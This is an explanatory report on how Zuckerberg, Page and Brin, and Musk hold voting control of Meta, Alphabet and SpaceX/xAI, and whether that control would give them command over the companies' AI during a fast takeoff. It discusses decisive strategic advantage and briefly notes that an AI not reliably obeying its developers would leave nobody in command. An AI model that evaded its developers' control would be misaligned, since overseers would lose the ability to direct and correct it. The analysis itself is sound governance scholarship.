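# Founder voting control at Meta, Alphabet and xAI, and who would command their AI

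## Shares, boards and a lead in AI

Four people hold most of the shareholder votes at three of the companies that build advanced AI. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, the founders of Google, together hold a majority at its parent company, Alphabet. Elon Musk holds a majority at SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company, and through it controls xAI, the AI developer he started in 2023. SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026 and sold shares to the public that June.

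| Person | Company | AI unit | Current model family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | Meta Superintelligence Labs | Muse |
| Larry Page and Sergey Brin | Alphabet | Google DeepMind | Gemini |
| Elon Musk | SpaceX | SpaceX Super Intelligence (formerly xAI) | Grok |

The names in the right-hand columns change quickly. Meta launched the Muse family only in April 2026 (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark*). It followed in October with what it called its most capable models (Meta, *Muse Wonder*, 2026) and in November with a small, cheap one for repetitive work (Mint, *Meta takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Muse Ember AI model*, 2026). Musk renamed his unit SpaceXAI in July and then SpaceX Super Intelligence in October, after President Trump began urging people to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to The Standard's *Elon Musk renames SpaceXAI to SpaceX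 Super Intelligence*. Some press coverage still calls it xAI, which is the clearest name.

### From a share to a chief executive

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. *The Facebook IPO's Face-Off with Dual Class Stock Structure*, a law-review article, explains that lawyers treat a share as a bundle of rights. The holder gets part of any profit the company pays out, part of the proceeds if someone buys the company or it closes, and usually a vote.

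At an annual meeting, shareholders elect directors and occasionally vote on something large, such as a merger or a change to the charter (the founding legal document, which fixes the rights of each class of shares). They do not vote on whether to buy more chips or release a model. The directors together form the board, which appoints the chief executive, can dismiss him, and approves the biggest deals. Many directors have full-time jobs elsewhere. Donald Harrison, for instance, joined SpaceX's board in 2015 as part of Google's investment in the company and resigned on 4 November 2026. Arroyo (2026) reported in *SpaceX director Donald Harrison resigns from board a day after US election* that he still works for Alphabet, SpaceX's largest shareholder after Musk.

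The chief executive then picks the other senior managers, who hire and instruct everyone else. An order to start training a new model passes from the chief executive through these managers to their staff, and a shareholder acting only as a shareholder cannot give it.

When a company has many small owners, they have little control over its managers. An owner who watches the managers spends their own time and money but shares the benefit with every other owner, so most don't bother. Sonnenfeld and Tian (2026), in *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, trace concern about this problem to Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means, who in 1932 described companies with so many powerless shareholders that a hired executive could run the company as he liked. Sonnenfeld and Tian think a dominant owner solves this problem, because that owner has the votes to hold the managers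 to account.

Oversight of management works best when the owner and the manager are different people. Zuckerberg is Meta's controlling shareholder, chairman and chief executive. Musk holds the same positions at SpaceX and is also its chief technical officer. Each of them can elect the directors whose job is to supervise him. At Alphabet, Page and Brin hold voting control, but the chief executive is Sundar Pichai, who has very few votes.

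### Ten votes instead of one

American companies adopted the rule of one vote per share fairly late. It emerged in the 1800s as legislatures moved away from capping how many votes a single shareholder could cast, and by the middle of the twentieth century most American corporations followed it. The law did not require them to, and some sold shares that carried no vote, which let the people in charge raise money without giving up control.

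Dual-class shares serve the same purpose. The company issues two kinds of share with the same claim on profits. Class A shares carry one vote each, and the public can buy them on the stock exchange. Class B shares carry ten votes each, and founders and other early insiders hold most of them. If a founder owns 10% of all the shares, all Class B, and everyone else holds Class A, the founder has 100 votes for every 90 held by the other owners. That gives the founder voting control, meaning more than half of all the votes, with a 10% economic stake. Stock exchanges call such a company a controlled company and let it skip some of the usual rules about boards.

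Google made dual-class shares respectable in Silicon Valley when it went public in 2004. Larry Page explained the reasons in Google's *Founders' IPO Letter*, part of the documents for the share sale. He wrote that outside pressure too often tempts companies to give up long-term opportunities to meet quarterly market expectations. He wanted to be free to fund, say, a project with a 10% chance of earning a billion dollars, and to make it harder for outsiders to take Google over. The precedents he cited were mostly newspapers. The owners of *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* all had two classes of shares, which observers credited with protecting serious reporting when quarterly results were poor.

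Page acknowledged that new investors would share fully in Google's economic future but have "little ability to influence its strategic decisions through their voting rights". He conceded that studies disagreed about whether dual-class shares depress a company's share price, and said he could not promise that Google's would be unaffected. He also argued that Google had a responsibility to the world to provide free and unbiased access to information, and that the share structure would help it do so. This is an early version of a claim that matters a good deal for AI, that the public is safer when a founder with good intentions cannot be outvoted.

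After the sale, Page, Brin and Eric Schmidt, then the chief executive, would together have 37.6% of the votes, short of a majority. All senior managers and directors, including these three, would have 61.4%. Page expected the founders' control to grow as shares changed hands, and it did. A ten-vote share generally turns into a one-vote share when its owner sells it, so each early insider who sells leaves those who keep theirs with a bigger fraction of the votes. In Google's *2011 Founders' Letter*, Page again justified the managers' control as a way to let them think about the long term.

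Facebook copied the ratio in its 2012 draft prospectus, giving Class A shares one vote and Class B shares ten. Zuckerberg, then 27, owned 28.2% of the company and controlled 57% of the votes, according to Raab (2012), in *Zuckerberg has iron grip on Facebook*. The stated reason was much like Google's. But while Page had asked investors to bet on a team and a way of working, the reason Facebook's general counsel gave four years later centered on Zuckerberg himself. Stretch (2016), in *Preserving Founder-Led Structure to Focus on the Long Term*, wrote that the board believed Facebook's future success would depend on Zuckerberg's continued leadership, and that it wanted to encourage him to stay. Stretch was arguing for a third class of shares with no votes, which would have let Zuckerberg give away most of his fortune and keep control of the company. Facebook dropped that plan in 2017, shortly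 before a trial over it.

SpaceX went further. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the company was considering two classes of shares, an idea Musk had earlier floated for Tesla. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reported that Musk held 85.1% of the votes when SpaceX published the filing in May. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) put his share of the votes after the sale at 82.4%, or 82.3% if the banks running the sale used their option to buy extra shares. SpaceX announced when the sale closed that the banks had used the option in full, so 82.3% is the better number. Musk's shares with ten votes each also let him elect most of the board on his own.

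People who defend this say that SpaceX's goals, such as reaching Mars, take decades, and that a board able to remove Musk after one bad year might wreck them. Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control* presents both sides. Critics answer that insiders have little reason to listen if nobody can outvote them. The Star's *Explainer-From Meta to SpaceX* (2026) describes this complaint as unusually fierce among groups that monitor corporate boards. Both arguments are mostly about the company's performance, and neither was developed for a company whose product might become too powerful for the market to check.

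### A lead in a takeoff

A takeoff is a period in which AI capability rises very fast, usually because AI systems are doing much of the work of improving AI. Better systems do better research, which produces still better systems, and each round takes less time. Nobody has seen a complete takeoff, and researchers disagree about whether one will happen and how fast it would be.

The takeoff lead is the advantage held by whichever developer is ahead while AI systems are speeding up AI research. Suppose one developer is six months ahead of the next. At an ordinary pace, its customers get a somewhat better model half a year early. Now suppose its AI systems take over the research and progress inside the company becomes ten times as fast. Six months later, when the second developer reaches the point where the speed-up began, the leader has made five years of progress at the old pace. These numbers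 are invented, and the real gap could be much smaller, because the leader might run short of chips or its rivals might learn its methods or steal its model weights (the learned numbers that make up an AI model, which anyone with enough computers can run).

The most extreme lead is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), called a decisive strategic advantage: a lead in technology and other resources big enough for its holder to dominate the whole world, including governments. Bostrom thought the chance of one project gaining such an advantage depended heavily on the speed of the takeoff. Many projects would advance more or less together if it took decades, but if it took days, one would probably finish before the next had properly begun. A takeoff of months or years could go either way. A takeoff lead is therefore much easier to get than a decisive strategic advantage,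 and a company could have a takeoff lead for years without coming near world dominance.

Control of the leading AI company would matter more during a takeoff because the practical limits on a founder with voting control could weaken. In ordinary times, Zuckerberg can decide what Meta builds, but he can't make anyone use it. Engineers who dislike an order can resign, and their employer needs them. A rival can also release something better. During a takeoff, rivals could fall behind, and staff could lose leverage once AI systems can do their work. A takeoff lasting months might also be over before formal checks had any effect, since shareholders meet once a year and a serious lawsuit can take several years.

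A founder's economic stake also restrains him less if a lead in AI could bring him power as well as wealth. When he wastes the company's resources, he loses money in proportion to that stake, which gives him some reason to be careful as long as he stands to win or lose only wealth. If the lead brought power over other companies or governments, the other shareholders would still have their claim on the profits, but the person with the votes would have the better claim to decide how the company used that power.

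All of this is inference about a situation that has not arisen, and some of it could turn out the opposite way. A government that saw a private company pulling far ahead would have strong reasons to intervene, and a majority of the votes gives control only if courts and officials uphold it. It is also uncertain whether any of these four people will have a lead to control. On 10 November 2026 Musk wrote that Grok 4.8, which he had not yet released, was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5, from the rival developer Anthropic (International Business Times UK, *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*, 2026). He predicted that Grok 5 would overtake Opus 5.5 within two or three months but offered no test results to support this.

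### Two questions that are easy to merge

Musk has 82% of the votes, but whether he would control an AI takeoff depends on the answers to two separate questions.

One question is whether the founder controls the company, that is, whether he can choose the directors and whether anyone can stop or remove him. Much of the answer is in charters, share registers and corporate law, and public companies have to publish most of what an outsider needs to find it.

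A separate question is whether the company's controller commands its AI. Operational command is the practical ability to have one's orders about training runs, computers, model weights, staff and releases carried out. Voting control does not directly give a founder this ability. Engineers with the right passwords start training runs on machines that other people keep running, and they normally take instructions from a manager several levels below the founder. At Meta, one of the managers in between is Alexandr Wang, who leads the superintelligence unit. If the AI system does not reliably do what its developers tell it, nobody in the company has full command of it, including the founder.

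Job titles are a poor guide to who would command a company's AI. When Google went public, Schmidt had the legal responsibilities of the chief executive, but Page described a company that three men ran together. Page and Brin looked after engineering, and often one of the three made a decision and told the others later. An outsider who knew only their titles would have guessed wrong about who directed the engineers. Titles could be just as misleading at an AI laboratory now. A founder may hold an unbeatable majority of the votes but leave the models to his managers, or he may give orders far below the level at which a chairman usually works. No company files a public document that lists who can start a training run or copy the weights, so evidence about who commands the AI has to come from what the founders and their managers have done.

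## How Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of Meta's votes

Anyone can work out from public filings how firmly Zuckerberg controls Meta, almost to the share. It helps to start with a simplified company.

Suppose a founder owns a fraction f of all the shares. All of his carry ten votes, and everyone else's carry one. For each share in existence he has 10f votes and the others have 1 − f, so his fraction of the votes is

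10f / (10f + 1 − f) = 10f / (1 + 9f)

A founder with 5% of the shares has 34% of the votes, and one with 20% has 71%. He has exactly half the votes when his fraction of the shares, f, satisfies 20f = 1 + 9f, so f is one eleventh, or about 9.1%. Above that, he wins every ordinary vote alone, and more shares only widen his margin.

The formula overstates a founder's votes if other people also hold ten-vote shares, as Facebook's early insiders did for years. In 2015 the holders of these Class B shares together had about 74% of the votes and Zuckerberg had 55%, according to Fortune (2015). A year later Fortune (2016) reported that he had 16% of the company and 60% of the votes, while the formula would give him 66%. Almost everyone else has since sold or converted their Class B shares, so the formula now fits Meta very well. Facebook's *Form 10-K* (2016) listed 551.3 million Class B shares in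 January 2016. By April 2026 there were 342.4 million, and people other than Zuckerberg held only about 0.55 million of them.

### The size of the cushion

Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) gives the results of the annual meeting in May. It does not list Zuckerberg's votes, but they can be estimated from its figures. The 342.3 million Class B shares and 1,758.0 million Class A shares present, in person or by proxy, carried 3,423 million and 1,758 million votes. Together, these 5,181 million votes were 92.19% of all the votes in the company, which implies a total of 5,620 million. If every Class B share was present, the other 2,197 million votes belonged to Class A shares, so Class B had 60.9% of the votes with 13.5% of the stock.

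Meta could issue 3,423 − 2,197 = 1,226 million more Class A shares before the two classes had equal votes and Zuckerberg lost his majority. Each new share gives one vote to someone else and takes none from him. He would lose his majority much faster by selling his own shares. When he sells a ten-vote share to the public, he loses ten votes and the buyer gains one, so his lead shrinks by eleven. Selling about 111 million shares (1,226 million divided by eleven) would therefore eliminate his lead.

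These figures count every Class B share as Zuckerberg's, but he controls slightly fewer. Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), the booklet that shareholders receive before the meeting, lists 341,823,978 Class B shares under his control on 1 April, or 99.8% of the class, held through a trust and a set of holding companies. He could also vote 639,347 Class A shares belonging to CZ Biohub, although he has no financial interest in them.

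| | All Class B counted as his | Corrected with the ownership table |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all votes | 60.9% | 60.8% |
| Share of all stock | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| New Class A shares that would end the majority | 1,226 million | 1,218 million |
| Class B shares he could sell before losing it | 111.5 million | 110.7 million |

The correction is small because the other Class B holders have so few of those shares left. By 1 October, Zuckerberg's share of the votes had fallen to about 60.6%, according to CNA's *Why is Meta creating a new class of non-voting shares*.

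Google Finance showed a Meta share price of about $747 on 25 September 2026. At that price, the cushion of 1,218 million new shares would cost buyers about $910 billion, nearly half of the company's market value, and the price would probably fall long before Meta had sold them all. Meta's employees received about 62 million Class A shares as ordinary pay in 2025. At that rate, pay in shares would take almost twenty years to use up the cushion if nothing else changed.

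Meta often buys back its own Class A shares, and each share it retires raises Zuckerberg's percentage of the votes without him doing anything. Meta reported $26.26 billion of these purchases for 2025, although it made none in the last quarter.

Each share Zuckerberg sells reduces by eleven the number of new shares Meta can issue before he loses his majority. He therefore could not sell 110 million shares, let Meta issue another billion, and still hold a majority of the votes.

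### What turns ten votes into one

The conversion rules are in the charter, which dates from 2012, when the company was still called Facebook. The October 2021 amendment changed only the company's name, according to H2O's online casebook *Amended & Restated Certificate of Incorporation of Meta Platforms, Inc*.

Under Facebook's *Restated Certificate of Incorporation* (2012), a Class B share becomes a Class A share as soon as its owner transfers it, unless the recipient is on a list of exceptions. The list includes the owner's spouse, parents, grandparents, descendants and siblings, and the siblings' descendants. It also includes trusts for these people, companies they wholly own, and the executor of the owner's estate. A charity can receive Class B shares and keep their ten votes each, but only if it agrees in advance that the shares will convert to Class A when the donor dies.

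"Transfer" here covers more than a sale. It usually includes a binding deal that lets someone else vote the share, so Zuckerberg could not simply pass his majority to an outsider while keeping the shares. Class B holders may agree among themselves how to vote if they disclose the agreement, nobody pays for votes, and the agreement either lasts no more than a year or lets each holder leave at any time. An owner may also pledge shares as security for a loan and keep voting them. Zuckerberg has pledged 12 million shares. If the lender seized them, they would convert, and he would be left with just under 60% of the votes.

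If Zuckerberg died, his shares would go to the people or entities he has designated, according to Meta's warning to investors (copy on TipRanks). Shares left to relatives or family trusts would keep their ten votes each, so a majority of Meta's votes could pass to someone who has never worked there. Shares left to a friend would convert to shares with one vote each. He could also divide his shares among several heirs, who would control the company only as long as they voted together.

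Meta's charter has no sunset, a clause that ends the extra votes of dual-class shares after a set number of years or after an event such as the founder's departure. Zuckerberg could therefore resign as chief executive and still choose the directors who appoint his successor. Some other companies with dual-class shares do have a sunset, and the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large shareholders, recommends phasing out dual-class shares over seven years. Facebook went public in 2012, so a seven-year limit would have ended Zuckerberg's extra votes in 2019.

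The Class B holders can convert the whole class at once by majority vote, which in practice means Zuckerberg can. Any change to the articles that set out the rights of each class also needs a separate majority of Class B. So even if the other shareholders outvoted him at a general meeting, they could not take away the ten votes attached to each of his Class B shares.

Zuckerberg would keep some power even if he lost his majority. Until Class B falls below 35% of all votes, Meta needs that class's consent to sell substantially all its assets or complete a merger that would end Class B's majority. Class B has 35% of the votes when f is about 5.1%, so a founder could sell enough shares to bring f well below one-eleventh and still stop a takeover.

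The board would also become harder to replace if Class B dropped below half of the votes. Every director now stands for election every year. Directors would then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, and shareholders could remove one early only for cause, such as serious misconduct. A new majority would normally need two annual meetings to replace most of the board. It would also need two-thirds of all votes to change the bylaws, while Zuckerberg now needs only half.

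The same trigger would end the shareholders' right to act in writing without a meeting. That right is of little use to thousands of scattered investors, who would have to collect signatures for more than half of the votes. Zuckerberg holds 60.8% of the votes, so he can use it alone, without waiting for the annual meeting in May.

### What the other shareholders voted for

Investors have repeatedly asked for equal votes and lost, including in 2015. In 2026, the pension plan of the investment firm NorthStar Asset Management asked the board to move to one vote per share over about seven years. The board opposed the proposal, repeating the familiar argument that the current structure helps Meta focus on the long term and adding that independent directors protect everyone's interests. The proposal received 1,313 million votes in favor and 3,648 million against, or 26% support.

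Meta does not publish voting results by share class, so support among the other shareholders can only be estimated. If Zuckerberg cast all of his 3,419 million votes against the proposal, the other shareholders cast 1,313 million votes for it and 229 million against, which is 85% support.

The assumption is safe because all the other shareholders together have only about 2,201 million votes, so the total against could not have reached 3,648 million without Zuckerberg's, and all but about 70,000 of the Class B shares were present. The calculation leaves out abstentions and shares that brokers held without instructions from their clients. Even counting all of those and all absent shareholders as opponents, about 60% of the votes outside Zuckerberg's control backed the change. NorthStar put support among outside shareholders at 88% in 2025 but did not explain its method, so the apparent drop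 may not be real.

The same subtraction works for the other proposals.

| Proposal, May 2026 | Support, all votes | Estimated support without Zuckerberg's votes |
|---|---|---|
| Annual vote on executive pay | 27% | 87% |
| One vote per share | 26% | 85% |
| Publish results by share class | 20% | 65% |
| Report on the use of data in AI | 10% | 33% |
| Assess data protection in AI chatbots | 7% | 21% |

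The Illinois state treasurer and a fund run by the asset manager Schroders submitted the third proposal, which would have made this kind of estimate unnecessary. They wanted Class A holders to be able to see when Zuckerberg had overruled them. Meta's board replied that shareholders could already make informed assessments from the company's disclosures. Shareholders can indeed estimate the Class A vote by subtracting Zuckerberg's Class B votes from the totals, because he holds nearly all of Class B.

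Most of the other shareholders sided with the board on the two AI proposals, and both would have failed even with one vote per share. The results give no sign that Zuckerberg's votes were blocking a majority that wanted closer scrutiny of Meta's AI. However, both proposals asked only for a written assessment, and an investor might reject one as paperwork but still want a say over bigger decisions.

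John Elkann, who runs the investment company Exor, was elected to Meta's board with 4,110 million votes for him and 859 million withheld. Excluding Zuckerberg's votes, about 55% were withheld. Elkann would still have won without Zuckerberg's votes, because a Meta director needs only more votes than a rival candidate, and he had no rival. In Zuckerberg's own election, about a fifth of the other shareholders' votes went against him.

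### Shares with no vote

Issuing non-voting shares is one way around the one-eleventh limit. Facebook tried this in 2016, in the plan that Stretch defended. A special committee of three directors (Susan Desmond-Hellmann, Marc Andreessen and Erskine Bowles) had studied the idea since August 2015 and recommended it unanimously. Shareholders would have received two new Class C shares for each Class A or Class B share they held. The new shares would have had the same claim on profits but no votes.

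Zuckerberg could then have given away all of his Class C shares, two-thirds of his economic stake, without losing a vote. Only a third of Facebook's stock would have carried votes, so a founder holding all the Class B would have needed just over one thirty-third of the company, about 3%, for a majority, down from one eleventh. He still could not have fulfilled his whole giving pledge and kept his majority. He and his wife, Priscilla Chan, had pledged 99% of their Facebook shares, which would have left them with 1% of a 16% stake, or 0.16% of the company.

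The company would also have gained, because it could have paid for acquisitions and staff in Class C shares without diluting Zuckerberg's voting power. Investors objected to this. A shareholder complaint published by the law firm Chimicles (2016) described his hold on management as an "iron-clad grip" and argued that the new shares would protect it from dilution. Analysts expected Class C shares to trade at a discount because they had no votes.

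In return, the plan contained a limit that the charter lacks. Reuters' *Facebook's Board Wants to Keep Mark Zuckerberg From Strong-Arming His Successor* (2016) reported that the board proposed converting his Class B shares to Class A if he no longer held a leadership position. St. Louis Trust, a wealth-management firm, described a transition period that would follow his death, disability or departure. He also agreed to convert all his Class B shares if his family owned less than half of that class.

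Shareholders approved the plan in June 2016 (Griffith, 2016, *Facebook Investors Approve Mark Zuckerberg's Three-Class Share Structure*), though Zuckerberg held 60% of the votes and could decide the matter himself. Investors sued, and he withdrew the plan in September 2017. He explained that the share price had risen so much that he could pay for his philanthropy and still keep control for the next 20 years (VOL.AT, *Facebook-Chef Zuckerberg lenkt im Streit mit Investoren ein*).

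So far he has been right. The number of Class B shares he controls fell 18%, from about 419 million in June 2016 to 342 million in April 2026, but he still has three-fifths of the votes. The investors who sued stopped Facebook from issuing non-voting shares, but the clause about his departure was dropped along with those shares.

In October 2026 Meta revived the idea, with a plan to issue one Class C share for each existing share and start trading in January 2027. This time the main reason is AI. CNA reported that Meta expected to spend $135 billion to $145 billion on data centers, chips and other equipment in 2026, and that heavy borrowing could hurt its credit rating. Meta forecast that it would need to raise "hundreds of billions of dollars" over several years, according to *Meta strikes deal to keep Zuckerberg in California after wealth tax concerns* (Méndez, 2026).

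Meta could probably have raised much of that by selling Class A shares without ending Zuckerberg's majority. Raising $500 billion at the September price of $747 would take about 670 million new shares and leave him with 54% of the votes. But it would use up more than half of the cushion, and he could then sell only about 50 million of his own shares before losing the majority. Class C shares remove this trade-off, because Meta can sell as many as buyers will take without changing his percentage of the votes.

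He also gets a way to raise cash. A ballot measure in California proposed a one-time tax of 5% on billionaires, and Zuckerberg had told Meta that he might move away because he could otherwise have to sell voting shares to pay it. He may sell 20% of his Class C shares immediately in exchange for promising to live in California, or wherever Meta has its headquarters, for eight years. These roughly 68 million shares would be worth about $26 billion if each trades at half the September price. Raising the same sum by selling Class B shares would have reduced his share of the votes by nearly three percentage points. A separate agreement restricts sales of the other 80% so that he cannot sell most of his stake and keep all of his influence.

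The special committee of directors that negotiated the plan also asked for a sunset, under which Zuckerberg's Class B shares would convert if he died, became disabled, left the company or greatly reduced his stake. He had accepted a similar condition ten years earlier, but this time he told the committee he would not support a sunset or any large share sale that reduced his voting control. The committee, which considered it "critically important" that he stay in charge while Meta competed in AI, went ahead without a sunset. Class A shareholders had no vote on the plan because Zuckerberg could approve it alone, according to Geo News' *Mark Zuckerberg's California wealth tax deal, explained* (2026).

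## How a majority of votes becomes an order that staff carry out

Zuckerberg's votes alone do not entitle him to tell a Meta engineer what to do. Meta and Alphabet are Delaware companies, and Section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation statute puts a company's business under the direction of its board. Alphabet's *Amended and Restated Certificate of Incorporation* (2022) and Facebook's 2012 charter repeat the rule almost word for word. SpaceX converted from a Delaware company into a Texas one in 2024, but Texas has a matching rule, and SpaceX's *Amended and Restated Bylaws* (2026) give all corporate powers to the board and people acting under its direction.

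Shareholders can rewrite the bylaws, a company's internal rules, but this gives them little control over its AI models. The Delaware Supreme Court held in 2008, in a dispute between the software company CA and a union pension fund, that a bylaw can regulate how directors reach a decision but cannot make a particular business decision for them. A majority shareholder who wants a model released therefore needs directors who will back him, a chief executive who will give the order, managers who will pass it on, and an engineer with the access to carry it out.

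### From directors to engineers

A founder with a majority of the votes can elect the directors. They are free to ignore him between elections, but he can respond by removing them. At Alphabet, holders of a majority of all votes can remove any director, or the whole board, at any time without giving a reason. Zuckerberg can do the same at Meta under Delaware's default rule, as long as Class B shares carry most of the votes.

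Musk has a second way to control the board. Under SpaceX's charter, the *Restated Certificate of Formation*, Class B holders alone elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, which would be five on a board of eight. They can also remove those directors whenever they like. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Musk keeps this power as long as he holds most of Class B's votes. He could therefore lose his majority of all votes and still choose most of the board.

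Each director has one vote on the board, however many shares that director owns. Meta nominated twelve directors in 2026 and classed all of them except Zuckerberg as independent, so he could lose a board vote on AI by eleven to one. He could then use his shareholder votes to remove the other eleven. All three boards set their own size, but directors could not protect themselves by adding seats for their allies, because the founder could remove the allies too.

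The board appoints the chief executive, so a founder who wants a new one needs a majority of the directors to agree. If they refuse, he has to replace them first. Lucian Bebchuk, a law professor at Harvard, told Reuters that controlling shareholders usually rely on this power to replace the board. SpaceX is unusual because its charter forbids the board to remove Musk without the approval of Class B shareholders. Meta's directors could dismiss Zuckerberg as chief executive, but he could then replace them with people who would reappoint him.

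The chief executive sets budgets, hires senior staff and decides how much authority to give them. At SpaceX he has "general supervision, direction and control" of the business, subject to the board, and the officers he appoints serve only as long as he wants them to. If one refuses an order, he can dismiss that officer or give the order to someone else.

Directors see only some of what management decides. Meta's *Corporate Governance Guidelines* provide for about one regular board meeting a quarter, and Alphabet's *Corporate Governance Guidelines* for at least four a year. Both boards can hold extra meetings. Meta's directors say that in 2025 they oversaw the company's development of frontier models (the most advanced kind) and its spending on AI staff and infrastructure. A board will normally see a plan to spend tens of billions of dollars on data centers, but probably not an order to restart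 one training run.

Below the chief executive, managers decide which teams get computers and which training runs go ahead. A big run takes chips away from other projects, so whoever schedules the runs has close to a veto. Managers rarely need to refuse outright, because they can report that the chips are busy or that the model needs another month of tests. A founder who does not follow the technical work may be unable to tell a real delay from deliberate stalling. He can replace a manager he distrusts, but the new one may report the same delay, possibly because it is real.

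Finally, the order reaches engineers with the credentials (passwords, digital keys and permissions) to start a run, copy the weights or make a model available to customers. An engineer can refuse by doing nothing. A manager can then dismiss that engineer and ask someone else, if anyone else has the same access and knows how to use it.

### Votes, a job and technical direction

Of the four, Larry Page comes closest to having only votes. He is not the chief executive, he has no technical post, and he needs Brin's votes to make a majority. If he wants Google DeepMind to do something and its managers disagree, his only formal remedy begins with the board. He can call people directly, and many would talk to a founder of Google, but they would be free to refuse his request.

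Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive and also controls a majority of its votes. He can therefore give staff an order himself, whereas Page would have to persuade Alphabet's board to act. To stop Zuckerberg, Meta's directors would have to hear about the order, meet and vote against him, knowing that he could remove them.

Musk has the votes and the chief executive's post, and he is also SpaceX's chief technical officer. A founder who directs the technical work himself can speak to the engineers without going through their managers and is more likely to notice when someone is stalling. The title shows that Musk is entitled to do this, but not how often or how well he does it. Zuckerberg has no technical title but might direct the work just as closely.

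Brin is an exception to this progression. He returned to hands-on work on Google's AI after ChatGPT's release in 2022, while Pichai remained chief executive. He can influence engineers directly, but if Pichai overruled him, he would have to rely on the voting majority he holds jointly with Page.

### When the board says no

Suppose the founder of one of these companies wants to release a new model, but the board votes to hold it back. Or suppose he wants to halt a training run, but the board votes to let it continue. In both cases he has to replace enough directors to reverse the vote, and how long this takes depends on the company.

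| Company | How the founder replaces directors | Shortest time | What could delay him |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Written consent | Same day | Up to 10 days if the board sets a later record date |
| Meta | Written consent or a special meeting | Same day under Delaware law | A federal notice period of 20 days |
| Alphabet | Special meeting only | 10 days after notice | The same federal rule, the bylaws and the search for new directors |

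SpaceX's charter allows shareholders to act without a meeting or prior notice by signing a written consent. As the main holder of Class B shares, Musk could use one consent to remove the directors that Class B elects and name their replacements. Those directors are a majority of the board, so he would not need to replace the others.

The old directors could slow Musk down by setting a record date, the day that determines who owns which shares for the consent. They may choose a date up to ten days after they pass the resolution. If they have not set one, the record date is the day Musk delivers his signed consent. It would be hard to surprise him because he is also a director, and each director must get at least 24 hours' notice of a special board meeting by phone or email. The board can act without a meeting only if every director agrees. The directors would therefore need to set the date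 at a regular meeting, or at the same meeting where they refused his order.

Musk can also call a special meeting of shareholders, but this is a worse option for him because it requires at least ten days' notice and the board may postpone it. Shareholders who want to nominate directors at an annual meeting usually have to tell SpaceX at least 90 days before the anniversary of the last one, but the bylaws exempt Musk from that deadline.

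At Meta, Zuckerberg could also remove and replace directors by written consent. Under Delaware law, this takes effect once he has delivered enough signed votes to the company. But when shareholders of a listed company act by written consent, Rule 14c-2, a federal securities rule, generally requires the company to send the other voters an information statement at least 20 days before the action takes effect. Meta's old directors could argue that they stay in office until the 20 days have passed, and they might be slow to send the statement. Musk probably avoids this delay because SpaceX's Class A holders have no vote on the directors that Class B elects.

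Zuckerberg's other option is a special meeting, which requires at least ten days' notice under Delaware law. Facebook's 2012 charter lets the chief executive or the chairman call one, but not an ordinary shareholder, however many votes he has. If the directors dismissed him from both jobs before he called a meeting, he could still act by written consent. Some of the procedure may have changed since 2012. Meta asked shareholders to approve a charter amendment in May 2024 (Meta, 2024), and in September the board adopted new bylaws that, according to Meta (2024), tightened the rules for shareholders who nominate directors. A hostile board could try to hold Zuckerberg to those rules.

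Page and Brin have the slowest route. Alphabet's charter forbids written consent, so they must call a special meeting, which any group with more than 20% of the votes can do. Delaware law again requires at least ten days' notice, and the bylaws may add to the wait. The federal 20-day rule also applies to meetings where the company doesn't solicit proxies, so three weeks is a more realistic estimate than ten days.

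Even a successful meeting would not immediately give Page and Brin a new board. They could remove directors, but only the remaining directors may fill the empty seats. If Page and Brin removed everyone, the seats would stay empty until another election. They would do better to keep a few allies in office, including themselves, since both have long sat on the board.

Page and Brin are also limited in whom they can choose as new directors. Stock-exchange rules require most of Alphabet's board to be independent. A controlled company can usually opt out, but Alphabet's charter allows this only if holders of two-thirds of the votes approve, and Page and Brin do not have that many. They would have to find enough independent people willing to replace directors who had just lost their seats for disagreeing with the founders. The new board would then have to either persuade Pichai to give the order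 or replace him.

A founder may never need to take these steps. Directors who see that the founder has the votes, and expect to lose their seats in three weeks, may give way immediately. Holding out would gain them only those three weeks, and whether the delay is worthwhile depends on what can happen to the model in that time.

### Days for the lawyers, hours for the engineers

A training run is a computer program running on thousands of chips, and an engineer with the right permissions can usually cancel it within minutes. The program regularly saves its progress in a file called a checkpoint, so someone can resume the run later and lose only the work since the last save. Starting a run may take hours if the code, data and chips are ready, but preparing a new large one can take months.

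Releasing a finished model can also be quick. An engineer can switch an app to the new model and switch it back if something goes wrong, but the company can't take back weights it has published for anyone to download. None of the three companies appears to publish how long these steps take, but the difference between hours and weeks is large enough that the exact figures matter little.

This gap favors a founder who is also chief executive. Zuckerberg or Musk could order a release, and engineers could finish it before the directors met. If the company published the weights, the directors could dismiss people afterward but could not reverse the release. A board's refusal therefore works best if the directors learn of the plan early and tell the staff directly that they have forbidden it.

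Those staff would then have conflicting orders. The chief executive of SpaceX is subject to the board's control, so an engineer ought to obey the board until Musk had replaced the directors. But the engineer would know that Musk might have a friendly board by the next day and could then dismiss anyone who had disobeyed him. Many engineers would probably obey Musk.

At Alphabet the delay helps whoever is already running the company. If Page and Brin wanted to halt a training run and Pichai and the board wanted to continue it, the run would continue for another three weeks while the founders organized a meeting. That may not matter much at today's pace of research. But if AI systems made research ten times as fast, three weeks would yield as much progress as about seven months do now, and the model might be finished before the founders won control of the board.

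### Knowledge, passwords and willing staff

A founder who wins this fight has new directors and perhaps a new chief executive, but they may not know how to train a model. Large training runs often go wrong. When chips fail or the model suddenly gets worse, a small team has to decide whether to change the settings or return to an earlier checkpoint. Some of what that team knows comes from past failures that nobody wrote up, so a new manager can read the code and still not know why a predecessor chose a particular setting.

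A board seat does not include access to the model's weights. The company owns them, but an administrator has to give each new person access, and a careful company may require a second person to approve it. If the administrators refuse or leave, the company can probably recover its systems with the help of whoever controls the hardware. This could take days or weeks, during which a founder might have full legal control of a model that none of his people could access.

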